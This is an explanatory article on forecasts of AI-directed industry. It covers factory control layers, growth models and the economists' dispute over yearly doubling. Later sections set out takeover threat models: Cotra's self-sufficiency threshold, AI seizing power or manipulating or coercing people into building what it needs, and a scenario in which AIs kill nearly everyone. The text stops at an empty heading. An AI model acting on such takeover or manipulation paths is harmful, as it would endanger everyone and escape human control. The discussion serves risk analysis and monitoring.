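# AI-Run Industry: Forecasts of Autonomous Mining, Manufacturing and Logistics, and the Evidence So Far

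## What it would mean for AI to run mines, factories and supply chains

In an AI-run industry, AI systems instead of people decide what mines, factories and freight companies produce and move, and handle most of the problems that arise. No country has one. Researchers disagree about whether any country will, and even more about how it would affect output. Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Most economists expect a few percentage points at best, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. One well-known estimate is that AI will add about 1% to US gross domestic product (GDP) over a decade.

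On the low estimate, an economy that makes 100 units of goods today would make about 101 in ten years, instead of the 100 it would otherwise have made. On the high estimate, it would make 200 one year after full automation and 400 two years after.

The two estimates rest on different premises, so a reader can accept both. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and thinks current systems are not close to that. The 1% estimate, as Binder describes it, is in effect a forecast for AI that keeps its 2023 abilities for ten years. The units also differ. Binder measures physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, arguing that prices would collapse once machines made everything, including more machines. Most of the dispute is about whether AI will reach the level Binder assumes,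 and how long industry would then need to build the machines.

### How much there is to direct

The world used 115.1 billion tonnes of materials in 2022, up from 92.1 billion in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production*. That is 14.4 tonnes a person. Because imports and exports cancel out globally, it is also roughly the amount extracted and harvested. Material use grew about 3.2% a year over this period, a rate that doubles the total in 22 years. Growth was slower from 1970 to 2020, with a doubling time of about 31 years. If output doubled every year and material use grew in proportion, material use would grow as much in one year as it would in two or three decades at these past rates.

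Almost half of the material is sand, gravel, clay, limestone and similar minerals, mostly for construction. In 2020, on a somewhat lower count of 95.1 billion tonnes, these non-metallic minerals made up 45.3 billion tonnes (48%), biomass (crops, grazed plants, timber and fish) 24.8 billion (26%), fossil fuels 15.4 billion (16%) and metal ores 9.6 billion (10%). China extracted about a third of the total. Excluding biomass, about 70 billion tonnes came from mines, quarries and wells.

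Those figures leave out most of the rock and water that miners and drillers move to reach what they want. The International Energy Agency estimates that producers of fossil fuels and critical minerals moved more than 115 billion tonnes in 2024 to obtain about 17 billion tonnes of usable product, as reported in Energi Media's *IEA: Only a Fraction of Extracted Materials Become Usable Energy Products*. This total is close to the UN's only by coincidence, since the two measure different things. A tonne of coal takes about seven tonnes of excavation, and a tonne of critical minerals such as lithium or nickel takes more than a hundred. Anyone automating a mine has to consider the waste rock as much as the ore, since trucks must carry both.

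The number of people who work in these industries is less certain than the tonnage. *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, equates 53 million extra jobs with growth of 1.5%, which implies about 3.5 billion people in work. Manufacturing had 14.1% of world employment in 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, and that share of 3.5 billion is roughly 500 million people. The only source for mining is a weak one, an article on a vendor's blog. Farmonaut's *Mining “21.4 Million” ILO* relays an ILO projection of about 21.4 million workers in 2025. Transport jobs are the hardest to count separately. About 7% of the world's jobs, or some 250 million, serve mobility in the widest sense, but that includes people who build vehicles and roads, so it overlaps with manufacturing.

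The workforce and output estimates have wide error bars, but they suggest that most of the industrial labour AI and robots would need to replace is in factories. Manufacturing has more than twenty times as many workers as mining. Mines produce something like 3,300 tonnes per worker per year because machines already do nearly all the lifting, and the people who remain mostly drive, maintain and plan. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026), drawing on UN industrial statistics, reports that manufacturing, mining and utilities together made up about a fifth of world GDP in 2024.

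### The layers of control, and a car door

In a factory, several layers of equipment and software connect the company's sales forecast to the motion of a press. Each layer has its own job and works on its own timescale. Engineers call the lower layers operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

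The Purdue model is the usual way to describe the layers. A team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published it in 1992, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry body. The technical publisher Packt lists six levels, and the OT Security Notes (2026) name the equipment at each. The time horizons in the table are rough.

| Level | What is there | How far ahead it works |
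|---|---|---|
| 0. Process | Sensors, motors, valves, the machines themselves | Instantaneous |
| 1. Basic control | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers wired to the machines | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2. Supervisory control | Operators' screens, alarms, systems that oversee many controllers | Seconds to hours |
| 3. Site operations | Manufacturing execution systems (MES), which dispatch and track work; archives of sensor data | Minutes to days |
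| 4–5. Enterprise | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software for orders, stock, purchasing and accounts | Days to months |

The main parts of a car's left front door are an outer and an inner panel of steel sheet, each less than a millimetre thick. A press stamps the panels, a machine folds the edge of one over the other, and robots weld on reinforcements where the hinges will go.

Production of the door starts with a calculation in the carmaker's enterprise-level planning software. Suppose the carmaker plans to build 5,000 cars in one week. The software looks up the parts list, finds one left front door per car, and subtracts the 1,200 doors in stock, which leaves 3,800 to make. If the press usually spoils 2% of panels, the plant must start about 3,878. The software converts that number into a weight of sheet steel and sends an order to a mill, typically weeks ahead.

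At the site operations level, the execution system turns the weekly number into jobs. It might assign the outer panels to the second press line on Tuesday's late shift, because that line will already have the right dies in place and changing them takes time. It also records which coil of steel went into which batch, so the plant can trace faults later. On the shop floor, an operator watches the line on a supervisory screen, adjusts its speed and responds to alarms.

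Below the screen, a PLC runs the same short program many times a second. It reads the sensors, works through the logic and switches the outputs. If no sensor detects a sheet in the press, the controller keeps the press open. At the bottom are the sensors and motors of the press, which shapes the steel.

If panels begin to split at one corner, the controller can stop the line and the screen can show an alarm, but neither identifies the cause. The steel may be slightly too hard, the die may be worn, or the lubricant may have run low. Somebody has to find out which, then choose between slowing the press, trying another coil, complaining to the mill, and building a different model of car until the doors arrive. Those choices involve every level in the table. In most plants, people make them by going to look and phoning each other. A system would have to make them too in order to run the plant.

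The mill that rolled the sheet steel for the door also has its own controllers and planning software, as does the mine that dug the ore. World output of iron ore passed 3.3 billion tonnes in 2024, according to Panorama Minero's *New Edition of the World's Leading Mineral Production Database Released*. The mine, mill and carmaker are connected mostly by contracts, orders and delivery notices. An AI system running one firm's factory would still have to buy from firms it does not control.

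Another obstacle within a single company is the buffer zone that security engineers put between the business network and the plant network. A sample set of rules in the OT Security Notes blocks all inbound connections from the business side to the plant side, but allows a few specific flows, such as copies of sensor archives. The buffer zone is meant to stop an intruder in the accounts department's computers from reaching a press or a furnace, but it also stops planning software from commanding the press directly. A company that wanted AI to direct everything from production planning to the machines would need to build a safe path through the buffer zone or place the AI on the plant side of it.

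Some engineers doubt that the Purdue model still fits, partly because many newer sensors send data straight to outside servers. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance defends the model as essential to designing control systems. Even where a plant's network no longer matches the model, decisions still have to be divided by time horizon, because a press needs adjusting far more often than a weekly plan is updated.

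### Automated, autonomous and AI-directed

People use "automation" for everything from a thermostat to a self-driving truck, which causes a lot of confusion about AI in industry. Three narrower terms are more useful.

A machine is **automated** when it follows steps or rules that people fixed in advance. A robot that welds doors is the standard example. An engineer sets each point on the robot's path, the angle of the gun, the current and the length of the weld, and the robot repeats them on every door. If a clamp holds the panel five millimetres out of place, the weld will be five millimetres off, unless the engineer foresaw the problem and added a sensor and a rule for correcting it. A furnace controller that adjusts the gas valve in response to the temperature is also automated, even though it uses feedback, because it applies a formula that somebody chose.

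**Autonomous** means that the machine senses its situation and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. For example, a driverless haul truck in an iron-ore mine tracks its position, slows behind another vehicle, and stops for a boulder that was not on the road an hour earlier. People wrote its software, but they did not list every arrangement of boulders and vehicles beforehand. The line between following a long list of rules and making a real choice is blurry, and vendors have an interest in blurring it further. Remote control is not autonomy, because a person still makes every decision from a safer place. Operators have handled radioactive material this way, through remote manipulators, since the late 1940s, as Binder notes.

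The truck's autonomy is also narrow. Dispatchers, planners and their software decide which shovel it visits and whether the mine should dig more ore this month.

Production is **AI-directed** when AI systems, rather than people, decide what to make, when and how, and handle most exceptions. For example, a system might set the week's production of cars and order the steel. Ordinary planning software that sent the order for those 3,878 panels' worth of sheet without human approval would still be automated rather than AI-directed, because it would be applying fixed arithmetic rules to a plan that people supplied. In an AI-directed plant, when demand for one model fell, the system would cut the number of doors and use the slack to bring forward maintenance on the press. It would also split the steel order between two mills if one was running late, and work out what to do when the panels split.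 People might still set its goals and spending limits.

The words "most exceptions" are an important part of that definition because normal weeks are easy to plan. If a system plans those weeks well but passes each disrupted week to a human planner, it has taken over the routine part of the job, and the planner is still directing production.

The first two terms describe machines, and the third describes how a whole operation makes decisions. A single site can therefore have fixed welding programs, autonomous vehicles and human planners.

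### Empty plants and full ones

The number of people in a factory is a poor measure of how far AI has taken it over. *Beyond chatbots* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, reports that the robot maker FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other FANUC robots around the clock, without lights, heating or human supervision. The plant opened about a decade before the neural-network methods behind today's AI came into wide use, so it cannot have depended on them. Sensors, navigation systems and careful engineering were enough. Even with nobody on the factory floor, somebody at the company still chooses which models to build and how many.

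The reverse arrangement is just as possible. In a clothing factory with a thousand people at sewing machines, an AI system could forecast sales, pick the styles, order the cloth and assign the work for each shift. Production would then be AI-directed, with as many people in the building as before. In a similar arrangement on a much smaller scale, Anthropic's model Claude has run a shop, choosing stock and prices while people did the physical work, though Binder compares watching it to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

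The clothing factory can cut waste and idle time, but its output is still limited by how much its workers can sew. Gains of that sort are well within the economists' few percentage points. A plant like FANUC's is limited by engineering work instead of manual labor, because people had to program each motion in advance, at what Binder calls massive cost. Output could double every year only if machines did the physical work and AI did the planning, programming and repair that now keep those machines running.

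## Who forecasts an AI-run industry, and by when

Most forecasts of very fast industrial growth come from researchers who study advanced AI and its risks, while most forecasts of small gains come from economists. The fast-growth forecasters expect output to jump first in places full of people, where AI directs the workers, rather than in empty factories like FANUC's.

### AI as the foreman

Carl Shulman, a researcher then working with the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, argued in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could greatly increase the supply of manual labor without better robots. He assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at cognitive work. Unskilled workers would wear headsets and carry smartphones, through which the AI would watch the job and coach each movement. Shulman supposes that hand motions make up about a tenth of the work in a rich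 country. If AI took over the thinking, office workers could switch to manual work and increase its supply roughly tenfold.

Shulman would have those workers build robots. Carmaking is 2% or 3% of the economy, and by his reckoning carmakers already produce enough machinery by weight for a billion human-sized robots a year. That is about right, since about 90 million vehicles a year at 1.5 tonnes each would allow 135 kilograms per robot. An industry ten times larger could make ten billion robots a year, and human manual labour would soon matter little.

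A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months. Shulman warns that this financial payback is faster than physical reproduction. A carmaker today spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output. To double in one year, an industry must build a whole new factory for that year's production, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. Shulman expects larger scale, better designs and savings on skilled labour to cancel the increase. The doubling time would then be less than a year at first, and months later. This estimate depends heavily on those savings, which he estimates only loosely.

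Two years later, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar arranged similar ideas into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human labour. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Smaller things generally reproduce faster, as bacteria do compared with animals.

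Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough factors:

- **More productive workers, about 2x.** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and coaching could bring everyone closer to the best.
- **Better-run organisations, about 3x.** Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
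- **More manual workers, about 2x.** People whose desk jobs AI had taken over would move to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round down. This is far more than AI could gain in the previous section's clothing factory by choosing styles and assigning shifts, because here AI also improves the sewing. But the first two factors probably overlap, since a firm is productive partly because its workers are. Leading firms may also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. The doubling of the workforce is the least convincing factor, because twice as many workers at a stamping press can't make twice as many door panels without a second press. Shulman acknowledges this limit on his own estimate of a five- or tenfold rise in productivity, which holds only "if you ignore the delay" in equipping the workers.

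Even so, Forethought expects physical growth to start later than rapid progress in AI and to be slower at first. Companies have far more recorded data on office work than on manual work, and software avoids the practical difficulties of physical work. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take one to four years. The largest difference is that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system almost as soon as it has trained it, while building the first million humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

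Davidson and Hadshar think that once robots do all the physical work, the number of robots might double in about a year, then faster as robots become cheaper to make. For an upper limit on speed, they look to animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats. Animals reproduce without smelting steel or making computer chips, so these comparisons show only that fast reproduction is physically possible.

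### Forecasts with dates

Neither Shulman's argument nor the three-stage model includes a calendar date. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives dates in a month-by-month scenario. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In 2028, superintelligent systems direct the building of robot factories in special economic zones. In the worse of its two endings, the robot economy fills those zones and spreads over parts of the ocean by early 2030, after which the AIs kill nearly everyone.

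The authors warned that "much of this is guesswork". At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. If the later steps still followed at the same pace, the robot factories would arrive in the early 2030s.

Binder also gives no start date for his yearly doubling. He writes that nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

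In a recorded discussion about AI in 2040, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, projected economic growth of about 10% a year by 2035, enough to double output roughly every seven years. They said economists would consider this forecast far too high and AI forecasters would consider it far too low.

Epoch AI also released a series of questions with Metaculus, a forecasting website, in April 2026 to get forecasts on robots from a wider group. The series accompanied Denain and Rivière's (2026) analysis, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. The table gives Metaculus estimates on 5 December 2026 for robotics questions written by the user who announced the series.

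| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will a general-purpose robot first manage to put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| How many robotics companies will pass a $100 billion valuation before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What share of high-precision reducers (the gears in robot joints) will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
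| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will make in a single year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will a state's forces deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

Forecasters expected robots to manage an easier task sooner. In June 2026, the median answer from 19 forecasters to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030.

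There were so few forecasters that a handful of them could shift any of these numbers. The questions are also mainly about skills, money and weapons rather than output. A robot that could build a house in 2032 might add little to output if it took a year to do it or cost ten times as much as a builder.

### Forecasts of small gains

The 1% estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a standard result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

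For the share, he starts with research suggesting that AI could do or speed up about 20% of the tasks in the US economy. Drawing on a study of computer vision, he assumes that firms would find it profitable to use AI on about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he averages the results of experiments on writing and customer support, which gives 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving on each task is about 14.4%. The gain over ten years is then:

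0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Higher productivity would also attract some extra investment. Acemoglu estimates that, with this investment included, GDP would rise by roughly 0.9% to 1.2% over the decade.

The result depends on experiments that tested AI tools from early 2023 or before. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by half, the same formula would give a gain of 25%, although economists trust it only for small changes. This would still be a one-time gain. The formula does not include robots that build more robots, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of office software on an economy with a fixed supply of workers.

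Other economists take very capable AI seriously but still expect limits. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may hold back growth, however good machines become at everything else. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 95 of them at no cost. The remaining five hours still need a person, so the same workforce can make at most 20 times as much. If AI can take over only 50 hours, output can only double.

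Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. He points out that if people must still handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The two sides disagree about how many tasks will be hard to automate, and for how long.

They also differ over whether displaced workers could do the tasks that remain. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots, raises this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Robots may do 99% of a job and still need a person on site for the rest. An accountant who has lost a job in Ohio can't do that work at a mine in Chile without moving there, so the first labor shortages could come well before output had grown 20-fold.

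Economists who stress hard-to-automate tasks are usually forecasting GDP, which includes haircuts, teaching and childcare. In Binder's scenario, factory goods would become so cheap that they might make up a small part of GDP even as their tonnage rose sharply. GDP could therefore grow slowly while steel output grew fast. Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive but sees no reason why that should slow automated industry.

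### Capability and its consequences

The forecasts differ in what they assume about AI as well as in what they predict from it.

| Forecast | What AI can do | What happens to output | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | Outthink the best human experts | Robots double in under a year, later in months | No date |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Roughly what it could in 2023 | GDP rises about 1% in total | Over ten years |
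| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Direct all work, then control robots as skilled as people | About tenfold, then doubling about yearly | No date |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Far surpass people at everything | A robot economy outgrows its special zones | 2028–2030, since moved back |
| Binder, 2026 | Match people at cognitive work | Physical output doubles about yearly | No date |
| Epoch AI's speakers | Keep improving and spread fast | The economy grows about 10% a year | By 2035 |

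Someone who expects capable robots in 2030 can still believe that permits, mines and the last few tasks that need people will limit growth to 10% a year. Better robots would therefore be evidence against Acemoglu's inputs, but would not show that industry can double in a year. Researchers could learn that only by measuring how fast an industry grows once it no longer needs people.

Some of the sceptics' best evidence shows that a machine can work for years without becoming common. Six years before the debate, Lee looked at Starship's sidewalk delivery robots and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. The roboticist Brooks, writing about driverless taxis in San Francisco, argues that getting a system to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. Binder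 replies that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when the technology's arrival date is uncertain by decades. That is a fair point about the long run, but it is little help in forecasting 2035.

### When AI could do without people

For AI safety researchers, the point at which an AI-run industry no longer needs humans matters more than its growth rate. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this as the point at which AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

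No AI system in 2026 is close to being able to maintain and expand the industry it depends on. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to repair power stations and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power plants. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with any heat or pollution they caused.

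The self-sufficiency threshold matters because an AI with goals hostile to people could, after crossing it, kill everyone without losing its own supply of electricity and chips. Cotra cautions that an AI might seize power much earlier, while it still depended on people for physical work, or might manipulate people into building what it needed. She therefore does not want safety measures to wait for the threshold. She suggests asking how a hostile AI would try to become self-sufficient and watching for those steps.

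In another Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra splits the path into three milestones that she applies to any sector. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce something, however little, without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow production more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise production, just as a chess computer plays better without a human partner. Cotra says no major sector has reached even adequacy, since tractors, for example, would sit idle without farmers.

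Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robot hardware. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because they are poorly controlled, which better AI would fix. Lee doubts their hands, batteries and, above all, durability. A cut on a human finger heals, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost more than it was worth.

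They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that future systems will be better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Lee accepts that people will try to automate these jobs, but he is less sure that removing the workers would make a chip factory much more profitable, since most of its routine work is probably automated already.

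Cotra and Lee disagree less about the period before robots take over. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people the existing AI systems depend on, and to track the number as it falls. She guesses that it is tens of millions today. If it dropped to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only that many people. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered across the world.

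### States that need neither workers nor soldiers

Governments might be able to do without their citizens well before AI could survive without people. Binder argues that rulers have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. If machines produced the wealth and the weapons, citizens would lose that leverage. He compares the result to a state that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its population, and warns that full automation could turn every country into such a state.

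He expects a similar shift between countries. A small state with automated factories could field more firepower than a populous one without them, and in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building automated factories. A country that was not the first to develop the AI could still be the first to build the factories.

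The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions when the wealth arrives may matter more than the source of the wealth. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A fully automated state would not need them, so the record of oil states may understate the danger of authoritarianism.

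Governments also serve people they don't need. Pensioners do little work and no fighting, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. That protection depends on governments continuing to hold elections and obey the results, which they have done partly because strikes and mass refusals forced them to. Binder thinks the outcome is open. The same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, and he regards politics as the main obstacle.

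Binder expects the early investment boom to draw more people into factories, since robots would still be scarce. Workers would then be most valuable to governments and companies while they were building the machines to replace them. This may give citizens some leverage, and that would be the time to bargain for a share of the output or a legal claim on it.

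## How fast an industry without human labour could reproduce itself

Once machines had replaced the last industrial workers, a country's population would no longer limit how many factories it could use. The limit would be how fast factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Economists have had the mathematics for this problem since the 1930s. Binder's forecast of yearly doubling comes from applying it to American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts.

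### An economy with one product

In a hypothetical economy where machines make only more machines, growth depends on three numbers: the value of machines needed to produce $1 worth of new ones a year (v), the fraction of machines that wears out each year (d), and the share of output that the owners reinvest instead of consuming (s).

Machines worth K produce K/v a year. The owners put sK/v back into the stock, and wear removes dK, so the growth rate is:

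g = s/v − d

Suppose $1.10 of machines makes $1 of new machines a year, a tenth of the machines wear out annually, and the owners reinvest all the output. The growth rate is then g = 1/1.1 − 0.10 = 0.81 a year, and output doubles in 0.693/0.81 years, or about 10 months. If the owners consume half the output, g falls to 0.35 and doubling takes about two years. Halving reinvestment more than halves growth, because the owners must replace worn-out machines either way.

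By Binder's count, the US economy had about $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and infrastructure in 2017, and its GDP was about $19.5 trillion, so its v was about 1.7. That is higher than 1.1, but the difference in s is larger. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Reinvesting much more would be pointless today because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

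### Four hundred industries

Real industries need each other's products. A steel mill uses ore, coal, electricity and rolling machines, and the maker of the rolling machines uses steel. Input-output tables record these purchases for every industry. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

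With many industries, the formula becomes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

- **x** is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is everything produced.
- **A** holds the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- **D** holds the goods each industry needs per dollar of output to replace worn-out capital.
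- **B** holds the capital each industry must own per dollar of yearly output.
- **g** is the growth rate, the same for every industry.

The left side is how much of each product remains after industry has used what it needs for current production and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at rate g.

The equation follows from the accounting in Binder's appendix, where an industry's output goes to other producers, replacement, new capital, households and exports. Binder sets households and exports to zero and assumes that all industries grow at the same rate, g. If output x requires capital Bx, then raising output by gx a year requires gBx of new capital. Watkins builds the capital term the same way in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*.

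A two-industry example shows how the matrices work. Each dollar of machines takes 40 cents of steel to make. For each dollar of yearly output, machine builders need 50 cents of machines and steel mills need $1.50. Making $1 of machines a year therefore takes 50 cents of machines at the builder's and 60 cents at the mill (0.40 × $1.50), or $1.10 in total, as in the one-product economy. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the growth rate is again 0.81. The full calculation adds up capital in the same way across hundreds of industries, including the mill's suppliers and their suppliers.

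In 1937, John von Neumann published the proof that such an economy has a fastest steady growth rate. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives his two main assumptions, which are that every good used up in production is made by some industry and that no industry makes something from nothing. If all the industries also depend on one another, the growth rate equals the interest rate. An economy growing at 80% a year would therefore have an interest rate of about 80%, which would change what was worth building.

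### The result for American industry

Binder filled in the matrices from US government tables that cover 398 industries in 2017. The capital figures cover only about 70 broader groups, so he gave each industry the capital needs of its group. He then added two industries, robots and data centres, to replace the workers.

In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees, since it works around the clock. For mental work, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one AI server running all year could do the work of about 130 people, who each work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment.

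The table shows growth per year, with the doubling time in years in brackets.

| How hard the plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency: day and night, with normal downtime | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
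| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

At emergency utilisation, the central case gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year before rounding, or a doubling time of about 10.6 months. Binder expects automated plants to run at a level between those in the last two rows of the table. With tenfold replacement costs and plants running as they do now, doubling takes just over two years.

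Binder wrote later that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in every row of his own table it cuts growth by more than 40%. A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing, because the plausible range for Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If the central figure is in the middle, the top is 100 times higher. At the top of the range, computing would cost about $330,000 per worker replaced instead of $3,300, and data centres would become one of industry's largest capital needs. But the cost of any given AI ability has been falling quickly, so a very high figure might not last.

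In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. The growth rate applies once industry has this mix, which Binder thinks would take several years to reach.

The result is broadly similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables. Excluding Ireland and the UK, whose data were unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54. He found no reliable data for China, the world's largest manufacturer.

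### The six-week robot

A robot that did $30 worth of work every hour of the year would produce $262,800 of value. If it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

This assumes that the robot works at a person's pace for all 8,760 hours of the year, never breaks down and costs nothing to run, and that its work stays worth today's wage. A robot that worked at half a person's pace for half the hours would produce $65,700 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five and a half months. If it also cost $100,000, payback would take a year and a half, and many companies would still buy one.

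In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assume a higher price of $100,000 per robot. Each robot takes over a $50,000-a-year job and returns five times that salary each year, so it pays for itself in under six months. They expect such returns to attract so much outside investment that the speed of construction would be the limit on growth.

As Shulman warned about his own estimate, a quick payback does not mean that industry would double as quickly. Later buyers would also take longer to recover their investment, because the wages robots compete with would fall as robots multiplied. The payback time is better evidence of how eagerly companies would invest than of how fast output would grow.

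### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would push miners into poorer deposits, and copper is the main worry. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now, and each halving doubles the rock that a mine must process per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that mines would need twice as much capital per tonne of copper if the economy grew to five times today's size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew to ten times today's size.

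Even so, he finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of industry, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. This estimate is reasonable for about the first three doublings. Beyond that, copper grades would approach about 0.1%. Below that grade, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would be ten times larger in under three and a half years.

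The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. If physical output grew in step with GDP and doubled every year, it would reach that scale in five years. Binder expects new technology to have changed production by then, so his calculation is better evidence for a few years of very fast growth than for decades of it with today's methods.

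Oil would run short sooner. Producers have already extracted about half of the world's 3.1 trillion recoverable barrels, leaving about 1.5 trillion. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take at least 2.5 trillion. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

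Binder's answer is to electrify, but that would slow growth. At emergency utilisation, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 a year with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, both at projected 2030 costs. Doubling would then take about a year and a half. The solar growth figure is probably too high because, as Binder has accepted, four hours of storage won't carry a grid through the night. This objection lowers the growth rate more than any other resource objection, by around 40%, but the remaining rate is still far faster than any large economy has grown.

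### Building time and chips

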